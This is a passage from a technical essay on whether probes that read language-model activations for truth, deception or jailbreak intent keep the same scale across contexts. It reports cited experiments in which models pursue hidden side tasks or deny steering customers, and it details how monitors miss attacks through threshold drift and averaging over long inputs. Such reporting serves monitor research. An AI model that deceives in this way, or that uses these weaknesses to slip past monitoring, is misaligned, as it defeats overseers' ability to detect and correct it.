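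Suppose that true and false reference statements average 2 and −2 before training, and a disputed claim scores −1, which gives it a calibrated score of 0.25. After training, the reference averages are 1 and −1. If the probe has become half as responsive, the disputed claim now scores −0.5, and its calibrated score correctly remains 0.25. If instead the probe works as before but the model has become less sure of simple facts, the disputed claim still scores −1, and its calibrated score drops to 0 even though the model's belief about it hasn't changed. The reference averages are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which has occurred.

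This is a serious concern for emergent misalignment, which may affect how a model treats facts in general. If training made all false statements seem more plausible, including the reference ones, calibration would subtract the shared change and understate the effect. Separate control statements can reveal some such problems. Sturgeon and colleagues found that in the most heavily trained models, scores for factual controls rose along with those for claims about atrocities, and they attribute part of the rise to a shift along the whole axis.

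Simple facts may also not share a scale with the statements under study. The published shifts for the original 15 personas at layer 30 allow a rough check. Under the system prompt, scores for simple true statements fell by 2.38 and scores for obviously false ones by 1.99, so the gap between them narrowed by 0.39. For statements about the persona's own era, the gap between true and false widened by 0.27. Persona fine-tuning narrowed the gap for simple statements by 0.44 and widened the gap for era statements by 0.67. An invariant probe of default belief would have kept both gaps constant. Layer 30 is a poor layer for testing this on Llama, but if the same pattern held at layer 56, calibrating with simple facts would put historical claims on the wrong scale.

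## Whether the zero point and the alarm threshold stay the same

A probe can keep the same unit in two contexts while its zero point moves. Scalar invariance rules this out by requiring both a_g and b_g in the labelled equation to stay the same across contexts. Anyone who compares raw scores between contexts, or uses one alarm threshold for all of them, relies on scalar invariance.

### An offset of 1.5

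Suppose a truth probe's readings for false statements average 0 and those for true statements average 2. Both sets are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a developer accepts any answer that scores above 1. This threshold is two standard deviations above the average for false statements, so 2.3% of them pass.

In a second context, every reading is 1.5 higher. False statements now average 1.5, one standard deviation above the threshold, so 84% of them pass. The AUROC is 0.998 in both contexts because the shift leaves the order of the readings unchanged. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true statements that pass and the share of false ones that fail, drops from 98% to 58%. If the readings had fallen by 1.5 instead, only 16% of true statements would pass, and the AUROC would still be 0.998.

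The AUROC for the pooled contexts is only a weak sign of the problem. If both contexts contribute equal numbers of true and false statements, it is 0.94, because some false statements from the second context outscore true ones from the first. Few people would guess from that figure that most false statements in one context were passing as true.

The formula for the probe shows where such an offset can come from. Let m_g be the point halfway between the average activation of true statements and the average activation of false ones in context g. Then

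a_g = w·m_g + b

Anything that moves all the activations along w changes a_g but not b_g, even if it has nothing to do with truth. Training on a single format does little to prevent this, because every example shares that format and so the fitting procedure doesn't select for a w that is insensitive to it.

### Raw text and chat format

One such change is the chat template, the fixed markers and role labels around each turn in a chatbot's input. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their truth probe on plain statements with no template or system prompt, then used it on statements in chat format. To check that the probe transferred, they put held-out true and false statements into the template and measured how well the probe ranked the true ones above the false ones. The AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 at layer 24 of Qwen 3 8B. A probe tested in its own format reached about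 0.98.

The absolute scores shifted. The researchers concluded that the template changes the probe's offset but not its direction, so they reported differences between groups of statements, or calibrated scores, instead of raw readings. The ranking stayed largely the same, but scalar invariance failed.

For Llama, the conclusion that only the offset changed is probably wrong. If the readings are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.98 means b_g is about 1.45 noise standard deviations, and 0.92 means it is about 1.0. The template therefore seems to have weakened the probe's response to truth or added noise, as well as moving the zero point. At Llama's layers 24 to 30, where the ranking in chat format fell to chance, correcting the offset would not help.

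Subtracting one group's average from another's removes a_g because both averages contain it. A monitor that scores a single answer has no matched statement to subtract, so it needs either a threshold suited to the context or another way to remove the offset.

### Setting the threshold on harmless text

A developer can set a probe's alarm threshold from harmless text alone. If its readings on that text are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a threshold of μ + 2.33σ gives a 1% false-alarm rate. If the developer re-estimates μ and σ in each context, the rate stays close to 1% because μ moves with the offset.

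This controls false alarms, but detection still depends on how far apart the two classes are. For a deception probe whose readings have the same spread in both classes, the share of lies detected is

Φ(2b_g/σ_g − z)

where z is 2.33 for a 1% false-alarm rate and 2.05 for a 2% rate. With an AUROC of 0.95, such a probe catches only half the lies at the 1% threshold.

A real probe can perform worse than this formula predicts. Given the AUROC of the falsification probe in *AgentDecept*, the formula predicts that it would catch about 80% of deceptive runs at the 2% threshold and 71% at the 1% threshold. The probe caught 56.8% and 18.9%. The comparison is rough, because *AgentDecept* set the thresholds on single neutral turns but counted detections over whole runs. Still, many deceptive runs evidently scored in the narrow band between the two thresholds. If a new context lowered every reading by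 the width of that band, and the developer kept the 2% threshold, the probe would miss those runs.

Small calibration mistakes matter for the same reason. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set their deception probe's threshold to give a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary chat responses, and reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, replicated the work and found a discrepancy in the released threshold-calibration code. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2%.

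A threshold that is correct for the calibration data can also be wrong for later traffic. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond AUROC* for detectors of jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to produce content it would normally refuse. One detector was a linear probe trained on 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. The researchers set its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then applied it to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts. They also tried setting the threshold on ToxicChat.

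| Model | False alarms on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

On WildChat, another collection of real prompts, the Dolly threshold gave false-alarm rates of roughly 15% to 26%. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could plausibly have raised the rate to about 9%, so sampling error doesn't explain these results. Setting the threshold on ToxicChat brought the rate back to about 3% to 5% but greatly reduced detection. With a 1% false-alarm target, the probe detected only 19% to 42% of jailbreak prompts on average, although its mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.95.

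These thresholds didn't transfer, but that doesn't prove that scalar invariance failed. Harmless prompts from real users may actually be closer to malicious ones than tidy instructions are, in which case an invariant measure would also flag more of them. The probe's training data could also explain the result, because 300 of its 800 harmless examples came from Dolly. To separate a change in the prompts from a change in the measure, a researcher would have to score the same prompts in both contexts.

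A stable false-alarm rate doesn't prove invariance either. If a new context raises every reading by one point, but its harmless requests are less suspicious by the same amount, the rate won't change.

### Long inputs in production

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. The researchers chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The first weight is the largest because attacks are rare.

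The researchers set the thresholds on short, ordinary prompts unrelated to coding, then tested the probes on coding prompts. False-alarm rates on short coding prompts stayed between 0.1% and 1.9%, so a threshold can carry over to a new topic. Long inputs were a much harder test. The researchers embedded requests in large codebases to produce harmless inputs averaging more than 900,000 tokens, and built long attacks in a similar way.

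| Probe | How it combines token scores | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear, moving average | Highest value of a short moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | Sum of the highest token score from each head | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
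| Rolling attention | Highest weighted average over a ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

The two linear probes are trained the same way but combine token scores into one score differently. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a 200-token prompt, the average is 2. In a 900,000-token prompt, it is −0.999, almost the same as a harmless prompt's average.

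Taking the highest score has the opposite problem, because a longer text has more chances to contain a stray high value. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt sets off the alarm 1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt does so almost every time.

Averaging the probe's scores over a longer text reduces the loading, while taking their maximum raises the intercept. Both can happen even if the model represents every token exactly as before. A comparison between turn 1 and turn 40 therefore depends on which tokens the probe reads. Reading only the latest answer avoids most of this problem, although earlier turns can still change that answer's activations.

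The results for conversations are less clear. The linear moving-average probe flagged 75.4% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 16.8% of harmless short requests. The rolling attention probe, which the researchers selected for further experiments, flagged 11.5% of the conversations and 6.7% of the short requests. However, the researchers designed the harmless conversations to resemble attacks that escalate over several turns, so the content changed along with the number of turns.

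Including the new context in the training data can help. An ordinary attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.9% of long attacks when trained only on short inputs. After training on long inputs, it missed 1.3% and had a false-alarm rate of 1.2% on long inputs, but the cost of training rose 22-fold. The rolling attention probe nearly matched these error rates without any long training examples.

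### Follow-up questions and the contrast score

*Telling FIBS* presents a way to remove an offset without finding a new threshold. It trains probes on FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. A transcript is labeled deceptive if the assistant's final response contradicts something established earlier, such as the result of a tool call. The label therefore depends on the text, not on which model the probe reads.

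About three quarters of the transcripts take an exchange from an existing dataset and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", with "Yes" or "No" as the reply. The original answer and the reply can each be honest or deceptive, and the data include all four combinations. A probe can't succeed by learning that "Yes" is honest, because "Yes" is a lie after a deceptive answer. Most of the remaining transcripts come from models that were playing deception games, facing pressure to lie, or continuing in the role of a disreputable assistant. The researchers balanced the two labels exactly and controlled for length and number of messages. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

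To score a new response, they append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and make two copies, one with the answer prefilled as "Yes." and the other as "No." The contrast score is the probe's reading on the copy whose answer would be a lie if the response was deceptive (here "Yes.") minus its reading on the other copy. They describe this as a way to remove context-specific bias.

The labelled equation shows how far that is true. In FIBS a high reading means falsehood, so let f be +1 when the original response was a lie and −1 when it was honest. After a lie, "Yes." is false and "No." is true, and after an honest response it is the other way round. The expected readings are

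"Yes.": a_g + b_g·f

"No.": a_g − b_g·f

The contrast is therefore 2b_g·f. The offset a_g cancels, but the slope b_g remains. The table gives invented readings after a lie.

| Context | a_g | b_g | "Yes." | "No." | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Turn 40, readings shifted | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Turn 40, shifted and half as responsive | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Turn 40, shifted and inverted | 3 | −2 | 1 | 5 | −4 |

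An alarm that goes off above 3 catches the lie at turn 1 and after the shift, but misses it when the slope has halved. When the slope has reversed, the alarm misses every such lie and goes off after honest responses. The contrast score can therefore correct for a failure of scalar invariance, but only where metric invariance holds.

The offset must also be the same for both prefilled answers. If a context adds u_g to readings for "Yes." and v_g to readings for "No.", the contrast becomes 2b_g·f + (u_g − v_g). A persona that rarely admits a mistake might well affect the two answers differently. The follow-up question can also shift the readings by itself, which makes it harder to compare turns.

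Two of the four kinds of probe in *Telling FIBS* are ensembles, which average results from six layers. For these, even an offset shared equally by both readings doesn't cancel exactly, because the paper converts each layer's score to a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), before subtracting. Readings of 2 and −2 become 0.88 and 0.12, a contrast of 0.76. With 3 added to both, they become 0.99 and 0.73, and the contrast shrinks to 0.26. Subtracting the raw scores would avoid this.

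Some evidence suggests that the method helps in practice. In a test on politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely, adding a follow-up question and using the contrast improved every probe on the larger Qwen models. An offset shared by all the transcripts couldn't have affected their ranking, so the improvement suggests that offsets vary between transcripts and add noise. The follow-up question may also help by drawing out information that the original answer didn't contain.

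The detection rates are harder to interpret because the researchers fitted a threshold to each setting, so the rates don't show whether a threshold carries over from one setting to another. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent may secretly pursue a second goal, they set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the probe's scores on harmless steps in the same scenarios, which fixed the false-alarm rate at 1%. With these thresholds, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 73.0% of the steps from the start of the secret task onwards. Another flagged only 21.8%, although the AUROCs of all four probes were within 0.05 of one another. The researchers set thresholds the same way in BashArena, a second set of agent tasks.

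The follow-up question also differed. For SHADE-Arena, the researchers asked "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", but this caused false alarms in BashArena's longer episodes, so there they asked about "a hidden side task" instead. A developer who switched questions would need to recalibrate the threshold.

One experiment compared two contexts within a single model. The researchers trained the model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and to deny doing so, while treating free users as the original model would. A probe flagged 94% of its denials to enterprise customers and 2% of the same denials to free users, both at a 2% false-alarm rate. The AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.75, so the change was more than a shift in the zero point. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona may in some sense believe it has no hidden goal.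 If so, the readings correctly reflected a change in belief. But a probe that worked badly under the free-tier prompt could have given the same result.

Thresholds may also explain part of an apparent conflict between studies. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide certain behaviours and found that two earlier lie-detection methods had balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.52 on these models, about what guessing would give. *Telling FIBS* reports AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.997 on eight models, seven of which come from that work. The newer probes had much more training data, which may be the main reason for the difference. But balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on a threshold, so a detector that ranks answers well could still score near 0.5 if its threshold is in the wrong place.

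### Interpreting a single answer

Even if a probe passes the scalar test completely, two answers that each score 2.0, one at turn 1 and one at turn 40, may call for different conclusions. Scalar invariance means that equal beliefs produce equal expected readings, but a reviewer has to infer the belief from the reading. Sočan (2026) proves in *Beyond Scalar Invariance* that scalar invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for equal scores to imply equal expected values of the latent variable.

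The reason is regression to the mean. A high reading usually reflects both a high latent value and some upward error, and the likely share of each depends on the group. Let ω (omega) be the proportion of the variance in scores that comes from the latent variable, and κ (kappa) the group's latent mean. Let C be the score converted to latent units, (s − τ)/λ for a single probe. The expected latent value, given the score, is

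κ(1 − ω) + ω·C

The less reliable the measure, the more this estimate moves from the observed score towards the group's average. If one group, R, has a latent mean of zero, the expected difference between a member of another group, F, and a member of R with the same score is

κ_F(1 − ω_F) + (ω_F − ω_R)·C

The difference is zero at every score only if the groups have equal means and equal omegas. Equal residual variances, the strictest of the usual levels, don't guarantee this, because omega also depends on how much the latent variable varies.

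Suppose the two answers that score 2.0 come from a probe whose loading is 1 and intercept is 0 at both turns. At turn 1, the average belief is 0 and ω is 0.8, so the best estimate of the model's belief in the first answer is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. At turn 40, the average belief has fallen to −1 and ω to 0.5, so the best estimate for the second answer is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5. The model is probably much less sure of the second answer, even though the readings are identical and the probe is scalar invariant.

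In ordinary psychological testing the effect is often small. Sočan reanalysed a ten-item resilience questionnaire with scores from 0 to 40. People with more education had a latent mean 0.34 standard deviations higher than people with less, and omega was 0.788 in the more educated group and 0.840 in the less educated group. Sočan tentatively treats a bias of up to 0.2 standard deviations as negligible, and the bias exceeded that limit only for people who scored 12 or lower. If omega were 1, there would be no bias.

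There is less reason to expect small effects with probes. A probe's reading of one answer may be less reliable than the sum of ten questionnaire items, and average honesty could differ between a friendly and a hostile conversation by far more than a third of a standard deviation. Averaging readings over several rewordings of a statement would raise omega if the readings' errors are largely independent. Comparisons of averages over many statements don't have this problem.

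The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common lies are. Suppose a probe catches 73% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers, both on a test set and in deployment. If half the answers in the test set are lies, about 99% of alarms there are correct. If one deployed answer in a thousand is a lie, only 7% of alarms are correct, even though the probe and the threshold work exactly as they did in the test. Scoring every turn also adds false alarms. In an honest conversation of 40 turns, the chance of at least one false alarm is 33% if errors are independent across turns.

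## Change over a conversation: the model's state or the measure

Suppose a truth probe scores the claim "Crystals can store healing energy" at −2 in the first turn of a conversation and at +1 in the fortieth. The user may have persuaded the model that the claim is true. Or the length of the conversation may have raised the probe's score for every statement by three points. Or the model may have spent thirty turns playing a spiritual healer, and the probe may now track what the healer would say instead of what the model believes. A developer would want to correct the model's belief in the first case, move the probe's threshold in the second, and replace the probe in the third.

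### Alpha, beta and gamma change

Researchers who evaluated management training in the 1970s had the same difficulty. Employees rated their workplace before and after a course, and the course could change how they used the rating scale as well as the workplace itself. Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager (1976) distinguished three kinds of change, which *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* (Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson, 1980) defines with examples. Alpha change is a real change in what employees are rating. Beta change is a change in how they use the scale, so an employee who rated some behaviour 2 before the course rates identical behaviour 3 afterwards. In gamma change, the employee's idea of what is being rated has changed, so that "peer leadership" means something different after a course about it.

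Bedeian and colleagues proposed a way to correct for beta change. Employees rate each item twice in each session, once for how things are and once for how they would like them to be. By the researchers' definition, real change can affect only the ratings of how things are, so any movement in the ideal ratings must come from the scale or from the meaning of the item. For each person, they fit a line that predicts the later ideal ratings from the earlier ones:

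later = a + b × earlier

If a differs from 0, the whole scale has moved up or down, and if b differs from 1, it has stretched or shrunk. The researchers then applied the same line to the earlier ratings of actual conditions before comparing them with the later ones.

For a probe, scores on undisputed factual statements could serve as the ideal ratings. In an invented example, false statements score −2 at turn 1 and 0 at turn 40, while true statements go from 2 to 3. The line through these points has intercept a = 1.5 and slope b = 0.75. A disputed claim that scored −1 at turn 1 should then score 0.75 at turn 40 if the model's belief has stayed the same, so a score of 0.75 would not be evidence of persuasion. This correction assumes that the scale changed in the same way for disputed claims as for undisputed statements.

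Medical researchers call the same problem response shift. Cancer patients who rate their health before and after chemotherapy may get used to nausea and give the same degree of sickness a lower score. Verdam, Oort and Sprangers (2021), in *Using structural equation modeling to investigate change and response shift*, explain a method that Oort proposed in 2005:

1. Fit a factor model with the same structure at both times.
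2. Force all the loadings and intercepts to be equal across times. If the fit becomes clearly worse, some response shift has probably occurred.
3. Free the loadings and intercepts one at a time to find which have changed.
4. Compare the latent averages, with those changes left in the model.

These steps amount to a longitudinal invariance test with three named kinds of failure. In reconceptualization, an item starts to depend on a factor or stops depending on it. In reprioritization, the size of a loading changes, and in recalibration, an intercept changes. The table approximately matches these terms to the three explanations of a changed reading. Applying this match to probes is an interpretation.

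| Explanation | Organisational research | Medical research | What changes in the factor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's belief changed | Alpha change | "True" change | The latent variable |
| The scale shifted | Beta change | Recalibration or reprioritization | The intercept or the size of the loading |
| The probe tracks something else | Gamma change | Reconceptualization | Which latent variable the reading depends on |

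Oort's method detects patterns in the scores but not their causes. If patients' pain scores fall by more than their other physical symptoms would predict, the analysis will classify the difference as recalibration of the pain item. Verdam and colleagues point out that the patients may instead have adapted to their pain or received medication that reduced it. They also warn that two different changes to the statistical model can improve its fit equally well, so researchers need knowledge of the patients and the treatment to choose between them. Researchers who use probes also need information beyond the scores, because some shifts in scale produce exactly the same scores as a change in belief.

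### When context should change a reading

A measure of current belief should change with some contexts. A model has no evidence about whether "The children are wet" is true of a picture it has never seen. If the text before the statement describes the picture as showing four children playing in water, the model should assign the statement a much higher probability, and an invariant probe's reading should rise.

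*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested how well probes distinguish relevant from irrelevant context. It used four Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Each test item paired a hypothesis, such as the statement about wet children, with a premise that supported or contradicted it. One dataset described pictures, and the other, EntailmentBank, covered school science. The probes gave each hypothesis a probability of being true. The paper defines the premise effect as the change in this probability from adding the premise.

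They then altered the premise and scored the errors, dividing most of them by the size of the premise effect. On this scale, an error of 1 means the probability was wrong by as much as the real premise had moved it.

| Score | Alteration | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Random characters replace the premise | Any change from the reading without a premise |
| E2 | An unrelated sentence replaces the premise | Any change from the reading without a premise |
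| E3 | The text calls the premise incorrect | A change in the same direction as when the text calls it correct |
| E4 | The text calls the premise incorrect | Any difference from the reading when the text calls it correct |

E3 and E4 test opposite assumptions, so they can't both be zero. E3 assumes the model accepts whatever the text asserts, while E4 assumes it relies on its own opinion of the premise and ignores what the text says about it. A fifth score adds up the cases in which a premise moved the reading in the wrong direction for its label.

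The results below are for logistic regression probes on Llama-2-7B with the science questions, at the layers where the probes were most accurate. Without a premise, the average probability was 0.50.

| Probe's training data | Supported hypotheses | Contradicted hypotheses | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without premises | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| With premises | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |

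Both probes responded to relevant premises in the right direction, even though one was trained without premises. But a string of random characters changed that probe's reading about as much as a relevant premise did. Training with premises roughly halved the error. E1 and E2 do not measure direction, so irrelevant text may raise some readings and lower others. Such errors could largely cancel in an average over hundreds of statements, but they would matter to a reviewer comparing two single answers.

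The low E3 and high E4 show that the readings mostly followed what the text asserted. In OLMo, instruction tuning strengthened this tendency in the later layers. A user who keeps asserting something false might therefore change the readings of related statements. It is unclear whether the model would then believe the falsehood or only work out what follows from it.

The response to context seems to depend at least partly on whether the model treats the premise as true or false. Schouten and colleagues moved the activations of a premise in Llama-2-13B towards the "false" end of the probe's direction. This lowered the probability of the hypotheses the premise supported by up to about ten percentage points and raised the probability of those it contradicted. They found no layer where a probe judged truth better than chance but ignored the premise, so choosing a different layer is unlikely to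 show what the model would believe without the conversation.

Long conversations change what models say they believe. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a debate, an attempt at persuasion, or reading or research. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted in 54.7% of cases. The figure was 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with facts, and only 1.7% after GPT-5 did its own research on political topics. Grok 4's stated political beliefs shifted in 27.2% of cases after it read long texts. The debates covered moral dilemmas and safety requests, and the researchers chose requests that one model had accepted and another had refused. Stated beliefs about settled facts would probably shift less often.

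Some of this change may have little to do with evidence. Geng and colleagues redacted up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each question, and the shifts did not consistently shrink. With conservative texts, Grok 4 still shifted in 90.0% of the cases in this smaller test after the largest redaction. The researchers conclude that the text's overall framing matters more than particular facts, but acknowledge that similarity in meaning is an imperfect guide to which sentences carry relevant information.

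The study measured only the models' outputs and left their internal representations for later work. Even the output measures did not fully agree, since after debates Claude-4-Sonnet changed its stated belief in 24.9% of cases but its choice of action in 40.0%. So a probe reading that changes during a long conversation may well reflect a real change, but a changed answer doesn't prove that the underlying belief has changed.

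### Factuality readings that invert

The most direct evidence about probes comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues' *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). Their main experiments used Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes-or-no questions, half with "Yes" as the correct answer and half with "No", and added each question to a conversation twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They then applied a logistic regression probe to the activations at the answer word to score how factual the answer was.

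The researchers summarised the readings with a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ is the correct answer to question q, and a⁻ is the incorrect one. A negative margin means that, overall, the probe scores incorrect answers as more factual than correct ones. In the labelled equation, the expected difference for each question is 2b_g. The margin therefore measures the loading and, like the contrast score, leaves out any shift common to both answers.

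In a warm-up experiment, they trained the probe on questions with no conversation before them. They then told the model that it was opposite day and that it should give the opposite of every real answer. After this instruction, they gave two examples, including an answer that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The probe's separation of correct and incorrect answers shrank after the instruction and reversed after the examples. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, and both results recurred in Qwen3 14B.

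Lampinen and colleagues suspected that this first probe tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. So they added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data for all later experiments. This resembles Jayabahu's fitting on a mix of ally and rival trials.

They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One was a published discussion of whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same throughout. The margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative in both, even though the probe's training had included opposite-day examples.

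The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows how often they were correct.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | Consciousness | Chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The correct answers to some of these questions are debatable, because there is no agreed test for whether a language model experiences anything. The researchers added the chakra conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous.

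The zero point also moved. In the consciousness conversation, the scores of both correct and incorrect answers drifted somewhat towards "non-factual". These readings therefore suggest that both a_g and the sign of b_g changed, although the margin alone would show only the change in sign.

The inversion doesn't seem to depend on a particular layer or script. Factuality became readable at around layers 24 to 26, and the pattern was fairly stable in later layers. When the researchers had the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the script as they could, the readings changed in much the same way. The inversion was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the 4-billion-parameter model changed little, perhaps because it is worse at processing context. Qwen3 14B answered the consciousness questions at roughly chance even without a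 conversation, so the researchers had no baseline for measuring a change.

Unsupervised probes were even less stable. Lampinen and colleagues ran contrast-consistent search 100 times and kept the 70 probes that were at least 90% accurate on general questions without a conversation. After a long conversation, many of these probes did worse than chance even on the general questions.

### Stable anchors and unstable questions

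A developer who used general facts as anchor items would have found almost nothing wrong in these two conversations. In the regression that Bedeian and colleagues propose, the later readings for these facts would be close to the earlier ones, so the intercept a would be near 0 and the slope b near 1. The developer would apply no correction and take the inverted scores at face value.

Suppose that true general facts score 2 on average and false ones score −2 throughout a conversation, while the score of a false claim about chakras rises from −1 to 1. If the general facts serve as anchors, with the average false fact at 0 and the average true one at 1, the claim has risen from 0.25 to 0.75. Because the anchors are stable, this implies that the model now represents the claim as fairly plausible. That could be right, but the scale could also have changed for claims about chakras alone. Psychometricians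 would call that differential item functioning, and adding more anchors unrelated to chakras can't rule it out.

The stability of the general questions also comes partly from how the researchers chose the layer. They picked the one where the probe worked best on held-out general questions in several contexts, including the conversations they were about to study. This is a reasonable way to find the most robust probe, but it favours layers where the general questions stay stable. A developer who had to choose the layer in advance might see more drift in these questions.

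The margins for anchor and disputed questions can even move in opposite directions. In one test, Lampinen and colleagues added a final exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user said the model had been undergoing evaluation and asked it to report any problems with its answers. The model's scripted reply criticised them. The margin for chakra questions then rose substantially, though not to a positive value. The margin for general questions fell, so the probe separated correct from incorrect answers less strongly, even though the model's accuracy on them hardly changed and was still 94.8%. The researchers suggest that criticising itself may have made the model less confident, but a smaller loading would also explain the result. In either case, a correction based on the general questions would have been wrong for the chakra questions.

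The best anchors would resemble the claims in dispute, but the conversation is also most likely to change the model's beliefs about those anchors. This problem is a matter of degree, and it can affect general questions too. In the conversation where the model comes to call itself a god, its accuracy on general questions about its identity fell from 90.0% to 63.3%.

### Role-play or a change of belief

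Lampinen and colleagues think the inversions come from role-play, not from a change in the model's knowledge or beliefs. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a language model about whether they are conscious. Gemma alternates between the two roles, and after a few turns its readings for consciousness questions swing back and forth with the role. By then both sides have seen almost the same arguments, so beliefs based on those arguments shouldn't change with every change of speaker.

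Their other evidence is easier to reconcile with a change of belief. Replayed conversations had much the same effect as conversations with Gemma itself, but text can persuade a reader who didn't write it. Two science-fiction stories, one about a civilisation inside the Sun and one about a language model that becomes conscious, changed the readings much less than the conversations did. This fits role-play because the model never speaks as a character who believes the story. But a change of belief would also explain it, since a reader who recognises fiction wouldn't treat the story as evidence. The partial recovery after the self-criticism is also ambiguous, because the final exchange gave the model a new role and told it that its earlier answers were wrong.

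If role-play is the right explanation, the probe may be tracking what the current character believes, which would be gamma change. The character in the chakra conversation presumably agrees with the ordinary assistant about sound in a vacuum but disagrees about chakras, which would explain why the probe's readings were stable on the first topic and inverted on the second. Opposite-day training wouldn't prevent the probe from tracking the character, because it teaches the probe to separate the truth from an instruction to invert every answer, and a character's opinions are false only on some topics.

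Sturgeon and colleagues found that historical personas changed what Llama said more than what it seemed to represent as true. The apparent conflict with the account above may come from where the claims were placed. Sturgeon and colleagues put them in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues scored answers in the assistant's turn. A probe that follows the speaker's beliefs could respond quite differently to the same sentence in these two positions. The studies also used different models and conversations, so this is only one possible explanation.

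A steering experiment gives some further evidence that more than the model's beliefs changed. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction in the activations just before the answer that predicted whether the correct answer was "Yes". Adding this direction without a prior conversation pushed the model towards answering "Yes". After the chakra conversation it pushed the model towards "No", while after the consciousness conversation it still mostly pushed towards "Yes". If the chakra conversation had changed only the model's opinion of chakras, adding the direction should still have pushed it towards "Yes". But this direction comes from a different token than the factuality probe's, and the researchers warn that the experiment doesn't test the causal role of the activations their main probe reads.

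So whether the inversion is a measurement failure depends on what the probe is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure default belief, which stays fixed throughout a conversation, the inversion is a clear failure, at least on questions that the model answers consistently without a conversation. If it is meant to measure current belief, the two-sided argument makes a lasting change of belief unlikely in that conversation but can't rule one out in the others. The study covers only a few conversations, most of them scripts that another model or an earlier user produced. The researchers also note that asking a question may change the role the model is playing.

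### Readings before and after a question

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) measured the effect of a question directly, though with probes for affective states instead of truth. Martorell and Bianchi studied eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the user. Four probes measured wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. To train each probe, they compared the model's activations under two opposing system prompts, such as instructions to be happy and to be sad.

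After every turn, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to rate the same state from 0 to 9. They read the probe over the response before the question and again at the token where the model begins its answer. For comparison, they read it at the token where the model begins its next ordinary reply, which is the same position with only the preceding user message changed. As another control, they replaced the rating question with one about the length of the previous response.

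The table gives averages over the eight models. The probe columns are in standard deviations, and the rating column is in points.

| State | Change in probe, turns 1 to 10 | Change in rating, turns 1 to 10 | Probe shift after rating question | Probe shift after length question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | −0.63 | +0.70 | −2.81 | −2.85 |
| Interest | −0.51 | +0.86 | −5.27 | −5.23 |
| Focus | −0.33 | +0.46 | −1.10 | −1.44 |
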